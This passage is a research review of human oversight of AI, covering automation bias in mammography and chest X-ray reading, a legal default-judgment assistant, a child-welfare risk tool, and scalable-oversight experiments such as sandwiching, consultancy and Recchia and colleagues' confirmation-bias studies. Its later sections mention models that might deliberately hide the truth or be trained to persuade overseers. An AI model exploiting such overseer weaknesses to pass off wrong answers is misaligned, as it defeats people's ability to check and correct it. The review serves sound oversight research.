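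Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another study in which radiologists with AI looked longer at flagged areas and less at the rest of the breast, although their overall accuracy improved. Readers' attention clearly shifts when they use AI, but the 6% drop in fixation rate in Taib's study seems too small to explain why readers caught so many fewer cancers.

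It seems more likely that readers see something doubtful and then dismiss it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected this of readers using the older CAD software, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides some support for it. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it. Between the two sessions, 168 individual readings changed from suspicious to normal, and only six changed from normal to suspicious. Of the changes to normal, 57 were wrong.

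With AI, these radiologists caught 75% of the cancers instead of 81%, but correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women instead of 67%. Youden's index, Povyakalo and colleagues' measure of ability, therefore rose from 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the AI alone. Average performance improved even though the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had previously caught and found only 16 they had previously missed. Without AI, they detected 134 invasive tumours of up to 15 mm and 134 larger ones; with it, they detected 15 fewer of the smaller tumours and six fewer of the larger ones.

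### Who is protected

Experience helped with the aneurysm program's false alarms, and probably with Dratsch's planted errors, but in the older mammogram data the best readers' performance fell most. These findings are compatible because the errors were of different kinds. A false alarm directs the reader to a particular spot, where a specialist may immediately recognise a harmless loop of blood vessel. A specialist may also see that a suggested category doesn't fit the image. When the software fails to mark a faint cancer, the specialist has no suggestion to check, only a weak suspicion, and the missing mark counts against it. The best readers in the older data also caught more of the difficult cancers unaided, so their performance had further to fall.

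This explanation is incomplete. In the older data, the best readers' losses were not clearly concentrated on unmarked cancers. That analysis also ranked readers by their test results, while the newer studies ranked them by training or years of experience. But Taib's experiment makes it very unlikely that experts are generally immune to wrong AI advice.

### Lesions that software and doctors both miss

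Software and doctors also tend to have trouble with the same abnormalities. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) found this with chest X-rays. Two radiologists graded 65 lung abnormalities by how hard they were to see. Twelve doctors then searched the images, first alone and then with the software's marks. The table groups the grades into obscure and distinct. Its last three rows count readings, with each abnormality counted once per doctor.

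| | Obscure (20) | Distinct (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected | 50% | 93% |
| Doctors with under six years' experience detected, unaided | 38% | 78% |
| Doctors with six years or more detected, unaided | 58% | 87% |
| Misses by unaided doctors | 126 | 93 |
| Of these, the software had marked | 44 | 73 |
| Of these, the doctor accepted the mark | 24 | 54 |

The software corrected 58% of the doctors' misses on distinct abnormalities but only 19% of those on obscure ones. This was because it marked a smaller share of the obscure abnormalities, and doctors believed those marks less often (55% of the time, compared with 74% for distinct ones). Less experienced doctors improved more with the software mainly because they had missed more of the distinct abnormalities.

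The doctors' misses overlapped with the software's about as much as they did for mammograms. The doctors missed 28.1% of abnormalities and the software missed 20.0%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same 5.6%, but the actual figure was 13.1%. This overlap limits how much the software could help, but it isn't evidence of harm, because the doctors recorded their findings before they saw the software's marks. Toda and colleagues warn that displaying the marks from the start might lead doctors to overlook what the software misses. Twelve of the 13 abnormalities that the software missed had been found by at least one doctor.

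### What happened in real screening

All of these experiments used small groups of readers and image sets with far more disease than a clinic would see. The best evidence from practice is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Only examinations that scored 10 were read by two radiologists, and the rest were read by one. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

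According to Sánchez, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI support, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The result for *interval cancers* is more important here. These are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. If AI support made radiologists much worse at finding the cancers that the AI missed, there would probably be more interval cancers.

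Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is good evidence that AI-supported screening as a whole did not leave more cancers undetected. It deserves more weight than any laboratory study in deciding whether screening programmes should use such systems.

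It is weaker evidence about which kinds of errors the radiologists made. The total reflects both any cancers they missed by deferring to the AI and the extra ones they found because of it, so the gains could hide a loss. Many interval cancers also could not have been caught by anyone. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 31%.

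If the same share applied in Sweden, about 0.55 visible cancers per 1,000 women went undetected in the group without AI. The upper end of the trial's 95% interval is 18% more interval cancers with AI, or about 0.32 extra per 1,000 women. If all of those extra cancers were visible, missed visible cancers would have risen by almost 60%. The trial's central estimate is fewer interval cancers with AI, so such a rise is unlikely, but the interval does not exclude it.

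Better software may not fix the remaining misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a system on mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would read the other 55%, so the cancers that the AI scores too low would also have the fewest human readers.

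To test directly whether the AI made the radiologists worse at finding cancer, researchers could run the same AI on the mammograms of the women screened without it. They could then compare how many of the cancers with low AI scores the radiologists caught in each group, allowing for whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram.

Radiologists can also ignore AI in practice. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial of about 55,000 women, the AI worked as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by a radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

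### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A doctor can check an AI's mark on an image by looking at it, but a chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check because doing so may take almost as much reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Checking the diagnosis is more like overseeing a capable AI system.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the chatbot's suggestions on three cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the doctors who received its ordinary suggestions. The training evidently didn't fully protect them, but it may still have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison. Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial compared bad advice with ordinary advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors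 would have done alone.

Wrong AI advice can also change what doctors do after they have read the evidence correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw breast images with risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. The wrong estimates had no significant effect on the trainees' BI-RADS scores, but they significantly worsened decisions about what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had scored correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. Two of the radiologists in Kim's aneurysm study said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up the program's findings even if they doubted them, which is a possible motive for this kind of deference.

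Other doctors have gained little from a chatbot that is usually right. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

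### Unaided skill after months of assistance

Long use of an AI assistant might also weaken the skills a doctor needs when the assistant fails. Some early evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Software that highlights possible growths works well while it is on. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

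A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, found that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres detected fewer adenomas without the software after it was introduced. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association between the software's introduction and lower detection remained after adjusting for other factors.

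These patients were not randomised, though, so those who had unaided colonoscopies after the software arrived may have differed from those who had them before, for example if doctors preferred to use the software on higher-risk patients. Seasonal changes or other trends could also have contributed, and three months is too short to show whether any loss would last. Using an assistant doesn't always erode skill either, since raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments improved with practice.

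If the decline is real, it makes over-reliance harder to measure. After months of routine use, doctors working unaided would already perform worse than they did before they had the assistant, so comparing them with aided doctors would underestimate how much the assistant had harmed performance. Researchers would need to measure unaided performance before doctors start using the assistant, and preferably keep a randomly chosen group working without it.

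## Court filings and child-welfare calls: reviewers who kept catching errors

Two studies, one on debt claims in Los Angeles and one on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, found that people using an AI assistant still caught many of its errors. In this kind of work, people can look up the answer or have information that the software lacks. By contrast, a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a faint shadow usually has only the same image to check it against.

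### Checking debt claims against the file

When a company sues someone over a debt and that person never responds, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so the court has to check the claims. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the county's main trial court handles as many as 30,000 such requests a year, and that its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused 4% outright, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections in 32%.

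The study covered seven legal requirements. For example, the company must have evidence for the balance and for every sale of the debt since the original lender wrote it off, and must have sued within four years of the last payment. The evidence is somewhere in a file that averages 55 pages.

The assistant, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model, retrieves the pages that seem relevant to a requirement and copies out quotations and tables. The software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model uses the rest to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives a short explanation with citations, which the reviewer can click to see the original page. The software's check guards against invented quotations, but not against a real quotation that the model has misread or an important page that it never retrieved.

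Sixty-six law students took 80 minutes of training, designed with one of the court's attorneys, and then reviewed 12 cases each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant and compared 204 pairs of reviews, each pair covering the same case. A majority vote of three trained annotators determined the correct answers. Accuracy on the average requirement was about 94% with the assistant and 88% without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points, and reviews with the assistant took about a quarter less time. The assistant alone would have scored about 93%.

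The study's published rates can be used to estimate how many defects the reviewers caught and how many sound claims they wrongly rejected. The other two requirements had no defects.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Wrongly rejected without AI | Wrongly rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
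| Request matches original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer mistaken objections. Reviewers also caught more defects with the assistant, 84% compared with 75% without it, but six of the eight extra catches involved a single requirement, that the company must not request more than it asked for in its original complaint. Some cases appeared in more than one pair, so the extra catches may involve fewer than eight separate filings. Of the 11 defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, reviewers caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. These numbers are too small to establish that the assistant improves detection, but they show no sign that it made detection worse overall.

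The assistant may have flagged the defect in a defective filing, so not every defective filing is a case where the assistant was wrong. Judging by its accuracy figures, roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. Reviewers who saw these corrected most of them, but reviewers without the assistant did slightly better on the same questions. So there was some over-reliance, though the gains from correct recommendations outweighed it. Worledge and colleagues don't report separately on defects the assistant passed as satisfactory, which would be the closest equivalent to cancers that mammogram software fails to mark. There may have been too few to study.

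Real court staff might do better or worse than the students. They know the work, but they have about four minutes per case, while the students had up to ten and a checklist. The unaided students were also much stricter than the court, which had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests even though six had serious defects. That leaves the court more room to improve. The experiment lasted only four hours, so it can't show whether people would keep opening the citations after weeks of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

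### A hotline with faulty risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score each call from 1 to 20 for risk. If a child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the tool flags the call, and the screener can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

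The county later discovered that the tool had calculated scores from incorrect information because some of its database queries had wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with those a working tool would have displayed. In the same researchers' second paper on the data (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), which analyzed 10,946 calls, the displayed score was correct for 22%, too high for 24% and too low for 53%. Most of the errors were small, but 69% of the calls that should have been flagged were not, and another 41 calls were flagged by mistake.

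The accident created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have run on purpose. If screeners had simply followed the scores, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was correct. Instead, among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigations of underestimated calls led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the other calls.

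The screeners took the tool into account. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the calls that merited a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. The researchers found no similar change between two earlier periods.

It is harder to say whether the wrong scores did any harm. The errors were not random, and the researchers could partly predict from the details of a case how far off its score would be. Fogliato and colleagues also found that screeners were more likely to investigate calls with scores that were too low than correctly scored calls with the same true score. The low scores are very unlikely to have caused this. More likely, these calls were riskier in ways that the true score did not capture, and investigations of them did lead to services more often. But if the low scores had discouraged some investigations, this extra risk could have hidden the effect.

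The study also had no group of screeners handling the same calls without a score, so it can't measure over-reliance. It doesn't show what happened to the children in calls that nobody investigated. It counts a score as "wrong" only if it differs from what a working tool would have displayed, so it doesn't test whether screeners can spot the bad predictions that a working tool also makes.

The evidence on mistaken flags is less reassuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated 57% of calls flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged calls. The lower rate could reflect screeners correcting errors, but calls flagged by mistake were also generally less risky, so a fairer comparison is with similar unflagged calls. In the later analysis, a mistaken flag made the odds of an investigation about 2.4 times as high, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead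 to services. The analysis included only 41 mistakenly flagged calls, and the increase (p = 0.02) did not meet the researchers' strict 1% threshold for significance.

If the increase is real, the screeners had more trouble with false alarms than with missing alarms, the opposite of the pattern among experienced mammogram readers in Taib's experiment. The county's rules may explain this, because a screener could investigate a low-scoring call without asking anyone but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged one.

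### What helped the reviewers

The screeners had information that the tool lacked, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's own records, which were still correct. The type of error probably helped too, because a database fault has little to do with how hard a case is for a person. A screener could easily notice a long history of abuse reports that the tool had counted as zero. Mammogram software and its readers, by contrast, tend to miss the same faint cancers.

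A randomised trial in Colorado also suggests that this kind of extra knowledge matters. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers who decided which families to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random. The score was based mainly on family history and did not include the new allegation, which the teams knew about. When teams could see the score, an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell slightly (p = 0.046). Visits for injuries fell by 21%, but that result, taken alone, was just short of significance (p = 0.068).

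The teams did not investigate more children with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the past, which left them more attention for what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. This is good evidence against a general rule that assistance hurts on hard cases, though "hard" here means hard for the team. The trial did not separate cases where the score was misleading.

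Reviewers can also avoid following wrong scores by paying little attention to any scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in another Colorado county, where some teams had a similar tool. They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they tended to say it gave too much weight to history or lacked context. In Allegheny, though, decisions did change when the tool arrived, so indifference can explain at most part of why reviewers there did not follow wrong scores.

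The law students worked from the same file as the assistant, but they had an advantage because they could check an answer much faster than they could find it. The assistant helped most with dates, balances and addresses, which a reviewer might otherwise have to search many pages to find. Its effect on chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, was not statistically significant. Citations can't direct a reviewer to a contradictory page that the assistant overlooked. The students saw a verdict alongside the evidence, whereas Jain and colleagues tried giving fact-checkers the evidence alone.

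It's less clear how much training mattered. Neither study compared trained and untrained people, and in the aviation experiments training did little to prevent automation bias. Many of the Allegheny screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well.

Responsibility for the outcome may help too, but it can't be essential. The screeners were making decisions about real children, but the students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes even though they were reviewing old cases and their decisions wouldn't affect any debtor.

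### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green thinks the evidence shows instead that people cannot reliably oversee government algorithms. He mentions the Allegheny result only briefly, as an exception. His examples include London police who judged facial-recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. He also cites American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and who tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

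Green also argues more generally that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

That is not true of every kind of checking. In the default-judgment study, the assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on all seven requirements, yet people who checked its answers corrected most of its errors and worked faster than those who started from scratch. Green could fairly reply that this task isn't prediction, since a court file can show when someone last made a payment but not whether a defendant will commit another crime.

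Allegheny is a better test of his argument because the hotline tool does make predictions. The screeners could add to those predictions because they had other information, and unlike Green's judges, they did not widen racial disparities. They investigated calls involving Black children more often than other calls, but the gap was nine percentage points both before and after the county adopted the tool. If the county had chosen which calls to investigate by the tool's scores alone, the gap would have been 15 points, though this doesn't show that a nine-point gap is fair.

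Green also complains that human oversight gives agencies false confidence in poor tools and leaves front-line staff to take the blame. Neither study tests this directly, but the Allegheny case partly supports him. The county had argued that the tool would do little unintended harm because staff used their own discretion. Staff did work around many wrong scores, but they apparently never noticed that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. Someone handling one call at a time may see that one family's score looks too low without realising that thousands of others are wrong too. To find a fault like that, somebody has to compare the tool's inputs with the original records across many cases.

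Green wants agencies to publish evidence that a tool suits its purpose, and that any planned human oversight works, before they are allowed to use it. The experiment with law students and the Colorado trial provide roughly this kind of evidence. Their results contradict his broad pessimism about human overseers, but they also show that an agency can test whether its overseers catch mistakes rather than assume that they will.

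## Non-experts questioning a chatbot about its own answers

The law students could open the court file, and the hotline screeners had heard the call. But someone who asks a chatbot a difficult question about surgery or contract law may only be able to check its answer by asking the same chatbot more questions. People who oversee very capable AI systems could end up in the same position, so it matters whether careful questioning can expose a model's mistakes.

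This is difficult to test because when a question is too hard for people to judge, nobody can say whether the overseers judged it correctly. *Sandwiching*, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, instead uses a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark those answers afterwards. If non-experts can find a method that works without seeing the experts' marks, it might also work on questions that no expert can mark.

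*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early experiment of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. It used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so marking them didn't require experts. Participants could talk to a chatbot but not retrain it. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test with texts of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

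| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone, a result called complementarity. But the experiment had only five people for each task, and the researchers left out the person in each group who did best without help. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the reading questions, so they already knew or could do more than the model, which the design doesn't allow. Both did better alone than the others did on average with the chatbot. In the mammogram trial, prompts seemed to hurt the best readers most, so these two may have been the most important people to check for harm. Bowman and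 colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the chatbot. People overseeing a model that is more capable than they are wouldn't get this feedback. The feedback probably didn't raise scores much, though, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the task.

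The chatbot sometimes made people confident in wrong answers. The participants' combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. Several people had found that checking possible answers in separate new conversations helped expose the chatbot's inconsistencies. One participant asked about a 1939 experiment on leadership styles and then checked two of the four possible answers this way, but both replies wrongly ruled out authoritarian leadership, which was the correct answer.

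Bowman and colleagues didn't separate out the questions that the chatbot got wrong, but their totals give a rough minimum for how many of its errors people corrected. Even if people kept all of its correct answers, they must have corrected about 28% of its errors on the exam questions and 30% on the reading questions. These minimums are only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the true figures could be much higher.

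### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer a less encouraging explanation for the gains. They used the transcripts from Bowman's experiment to count the messages people sent to the chatbot. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. According to the shorter version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The pattern was the same in a replication with a stronger model.

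One might expect the opposite if cross-examining the chatbot made people accurate. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

This strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and follows the model on the rest. Let *r* be the model's accuracy on the questions the person knows, and *q* its accuracy on the others. Then

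$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{person with model} &= k + (1-k)q \\
\text{model alone} &= kr + (1-k)q \\
\text{gain over the model} &= k(1-r)
\end{aligned}
$$

The gain equals the share of questions that the person knows the answer to and the model gets wrong. It requires no skill at judging the model's arguments, and it disappears as *r* approaches 1, where the model knows everything the person knows.

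Bowman's participants could have scored 57.2% on the exam questions without help by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. To beat the model by 9.8 points only by correcting it on questions they knew, they would need it to be wrong on about 23% of those questions. This is plausible, since it was wrong on 34% of exam questions overall. The calculation is rough, because people also half-know things and are sometimes sure of wrong answers, but it shows that such corrections could account for the entire gain.

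The message counts are weaker evidence that people used this strategy. People probably sent more messages about harder questions, which they would also have got wrong more often, so the counts can't show whether the questioning helped.

The strategy also can't explain the gain on the reading questions, because people had no time to read the texts and so rarely knew the answers. On these questions, accuracy was not significantly related to the number of messages. Many participants asked the chatbot for a quotation and then searched the text for it, much as the law students clicked on citations. This is better evidence that people can check a model's work, but these participants had the text to check it against.

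### A consultant that chooses its own answer

In a set-up researchers call *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer and a person decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position.

In many consultancy experiments, the researchers choose which answer the AI must defend, and half the time they choose the wrong one. A person who always believes the AI then scores 50%, which is easy to improve on. In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses the answer itself, so a person who always believes the AI scores as well as the AI does. This setup is closer to how people use chatbots, and its baseline is much harder for a new oversight method to beat.

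Debates between two AIs have done better than consultancy, by 4–10% in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025). But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any method had beaten open consultancy. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in *Open consultancy*, had in mind an even harder version, in which developers train the AI to be as convincing as possible. Recchia and colleagues used ordinary chatbots without this training.

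### Talking people out of right answers

For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions and access to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers had already tested GPT-3.5 on all the questions, and they gave each person three it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly.

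Participants knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. The researchers taught them the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended and told them not to look anything up. Each person made a first guess, talked to the chatbot and then gave a final answer, spending about seven minutes on each question.

People's first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71% of the time. If they had always accepted GPT-3.5's original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time, which is significantly better (p = 0.007).

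Participants gave the right answer to 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. Their overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the 576 questions that it had got right. So they corrected 72 of its errors but got about 103 questions wrong that it had originally answered correctly. They would have beaten the chatbot if they had rejected fewer of its right answers, even without catching more of its mistakes. Some of the 103 may not have been rejections, though, because GPT-3.5 didn't always repeat its original answer.

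There are also signs of over-reliance. People became more confident in GPT-3.5's original answer after the conversation even when it was wrong. The average shift would take someone from 50% sure to 69% sure. When the answer was right, the shift would take them from 50% to 82%, so people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended in a correction. In 20, the chatbot itself switched to the right answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. The other 12 included a few lucky guesses and four cases in which people seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Successful questioning therefore corrected about a fifth of the chatbot's errors. Catching contradictions might work less well on a stronger model, which could give wrong answers without contradicting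 itself, or on one that was deliberately hiding the truth.

Before the conversation, about half the participants also read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, much like a single round of debate. The researchers hoped this would make people consider that the chatbot might be wrong. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much accuracy improved. Participants who read the arguments did do better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong (p < 0.001).

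That is the most hopeful result in the experiment, but it came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers had planned to test whether the arguments helped people distinguish GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones, and they found no significant effect (p = 0.48). The arguments may simply have made people warier of everything the chatbot told them. Their accuracy didn't noticeably fall when the chatbot was right, but the probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate overall than the other group's.

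### Twenty minutes of web research

The first experiment may not have been a fair test of what overseers can do, because its participants were recruited from an online panel and had no way to look anything up. So Recchia and colleagues ran a second experiment with 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. In one Lojban question, the two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed by a single word.

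The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer and its reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any other AI, and gave a last estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and the freelancers knew it was usually right.

Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its own answer. For the Lojban translation, the questions included what the two disputed words meant.

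| | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| Freelancers who also saw its research questions | 73% |

Overall, neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In the first wave of 67 freelancers, those with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). In the second wave, the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and explicitly allowed more time for research. The difference disappeared, but neither group did noticeably better than GPT-4.

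Freelancers who had the research questions moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers just as much as the others did, but moved less towards its right answers, so the questions seem to have weakened their trust only where it was warranted. Part of the problem was the quality of the questions, since a model can't reliably point people to errors it can't detect. Specialists reviewed the questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for those that GPT-4 had labelled high priority.

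### Becoming surer of a wrong answer

After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount information that conflicts with it. Unlike automation bias, which concerns trust in machines, confirmation bias can affect any belief. Someone who has just read a plausible answer may look up the facts it mentions, find that several are true and conclude that the answer must be right, even though a wrong legal opinion, for example, can cite plenty of real law.

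The freelancers' own explanations fit this description. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One, who had struggled with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Becoming more confident in this way can be reasonable rather than biased. If a source is usually right and 20 minutes of searching turns up no evidence against it, it makes sense to trust it somewhat more. A person who does so will also become more confident in some wrong answers, because the evidence against those answers is hard to find. The freelancers' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so they did learn something from their research. To separate bias from reasonable inference, the researchers would have needed another group who did the same research before seeing GPT-4's answer. Either explanation is a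 problem for oversight, because a person who has checked a wrong answer and become surer of it is less useful than one who knows they can't tell whether it is right.

Recchia and colleagues also worry about what they call *implicit consultancy*. An overseer who has not seen the model's answer may still know or guess it, and this belief could bias their judgement. Suppose a company asks someone to judge whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The overseer already knows what the model claims, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is often right about other things. Their employer may also want a favourable verdict. Hiding the model's answer from this overseer would do little good.

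The concern is reasonable, but neither experiment tested it, because everyone in the second experiment saw the model's answer and everyone in the first could ask for it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that future studies of oversight methods could show people the model's answer first, to check whether the methods still work when people already lean towards believing it.

### Ten people without AI

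Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to research the same 48 questions without seeing anything from GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as the freelancers who had its answers.

These ten people's scores varied much more than those in the groups that saw GPT-4's answers, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6. The smaller spread in those groups is what one would expect if people mostly followed GPT-4, since anyone who always did so would score exactly 75%. The two best of the ten got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 freelancers, and the two worst got 24 and 28. GPT-4 got only 36 right, so the two best must have correctly answered at least seven and six of the 12 that it got wrong. Its answers may have raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong ones' without changing the average.

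With only ten people in the unaided group, the averages are weak evidence. A rough 95% interval for the group's accuracy runs from 64% to 82%, so GPT-4's answers could have raised or lowered accuracy by several points. The top scores are stronger evidence, because if seeing GPT-4's answers made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that the two best of all 116 people were both among these ten. But that calculation was chosen after seeing the surprising result, and it assumes that the groups were otherwise alike. The researchers recruited the ten separately instead of assigning people to the groups at random, and they treat the comparison as exploratory.

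They also tried to reproduce whatever the two best researchers had done. They trained a later model, GPT-4o, on records of those researchers' web searches and had it generate similar records for new questions. Its answers were no more accurate than when it answered directly.

The results suggest that people who had both web research and GPT-4 could have been much more accurate. They were right about three-quarters of the time, roughly the same as web research alone or GPT-4 alone. If the errors of web research and GPT-4 were independent, at least one of the two would have been right on 93% of the questions. The true figure is probably lower, because a question that is hard to research may also be hard for GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues don't report how often the ten people and GPT-4 were wrong on the same questions.

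### How far the results reach

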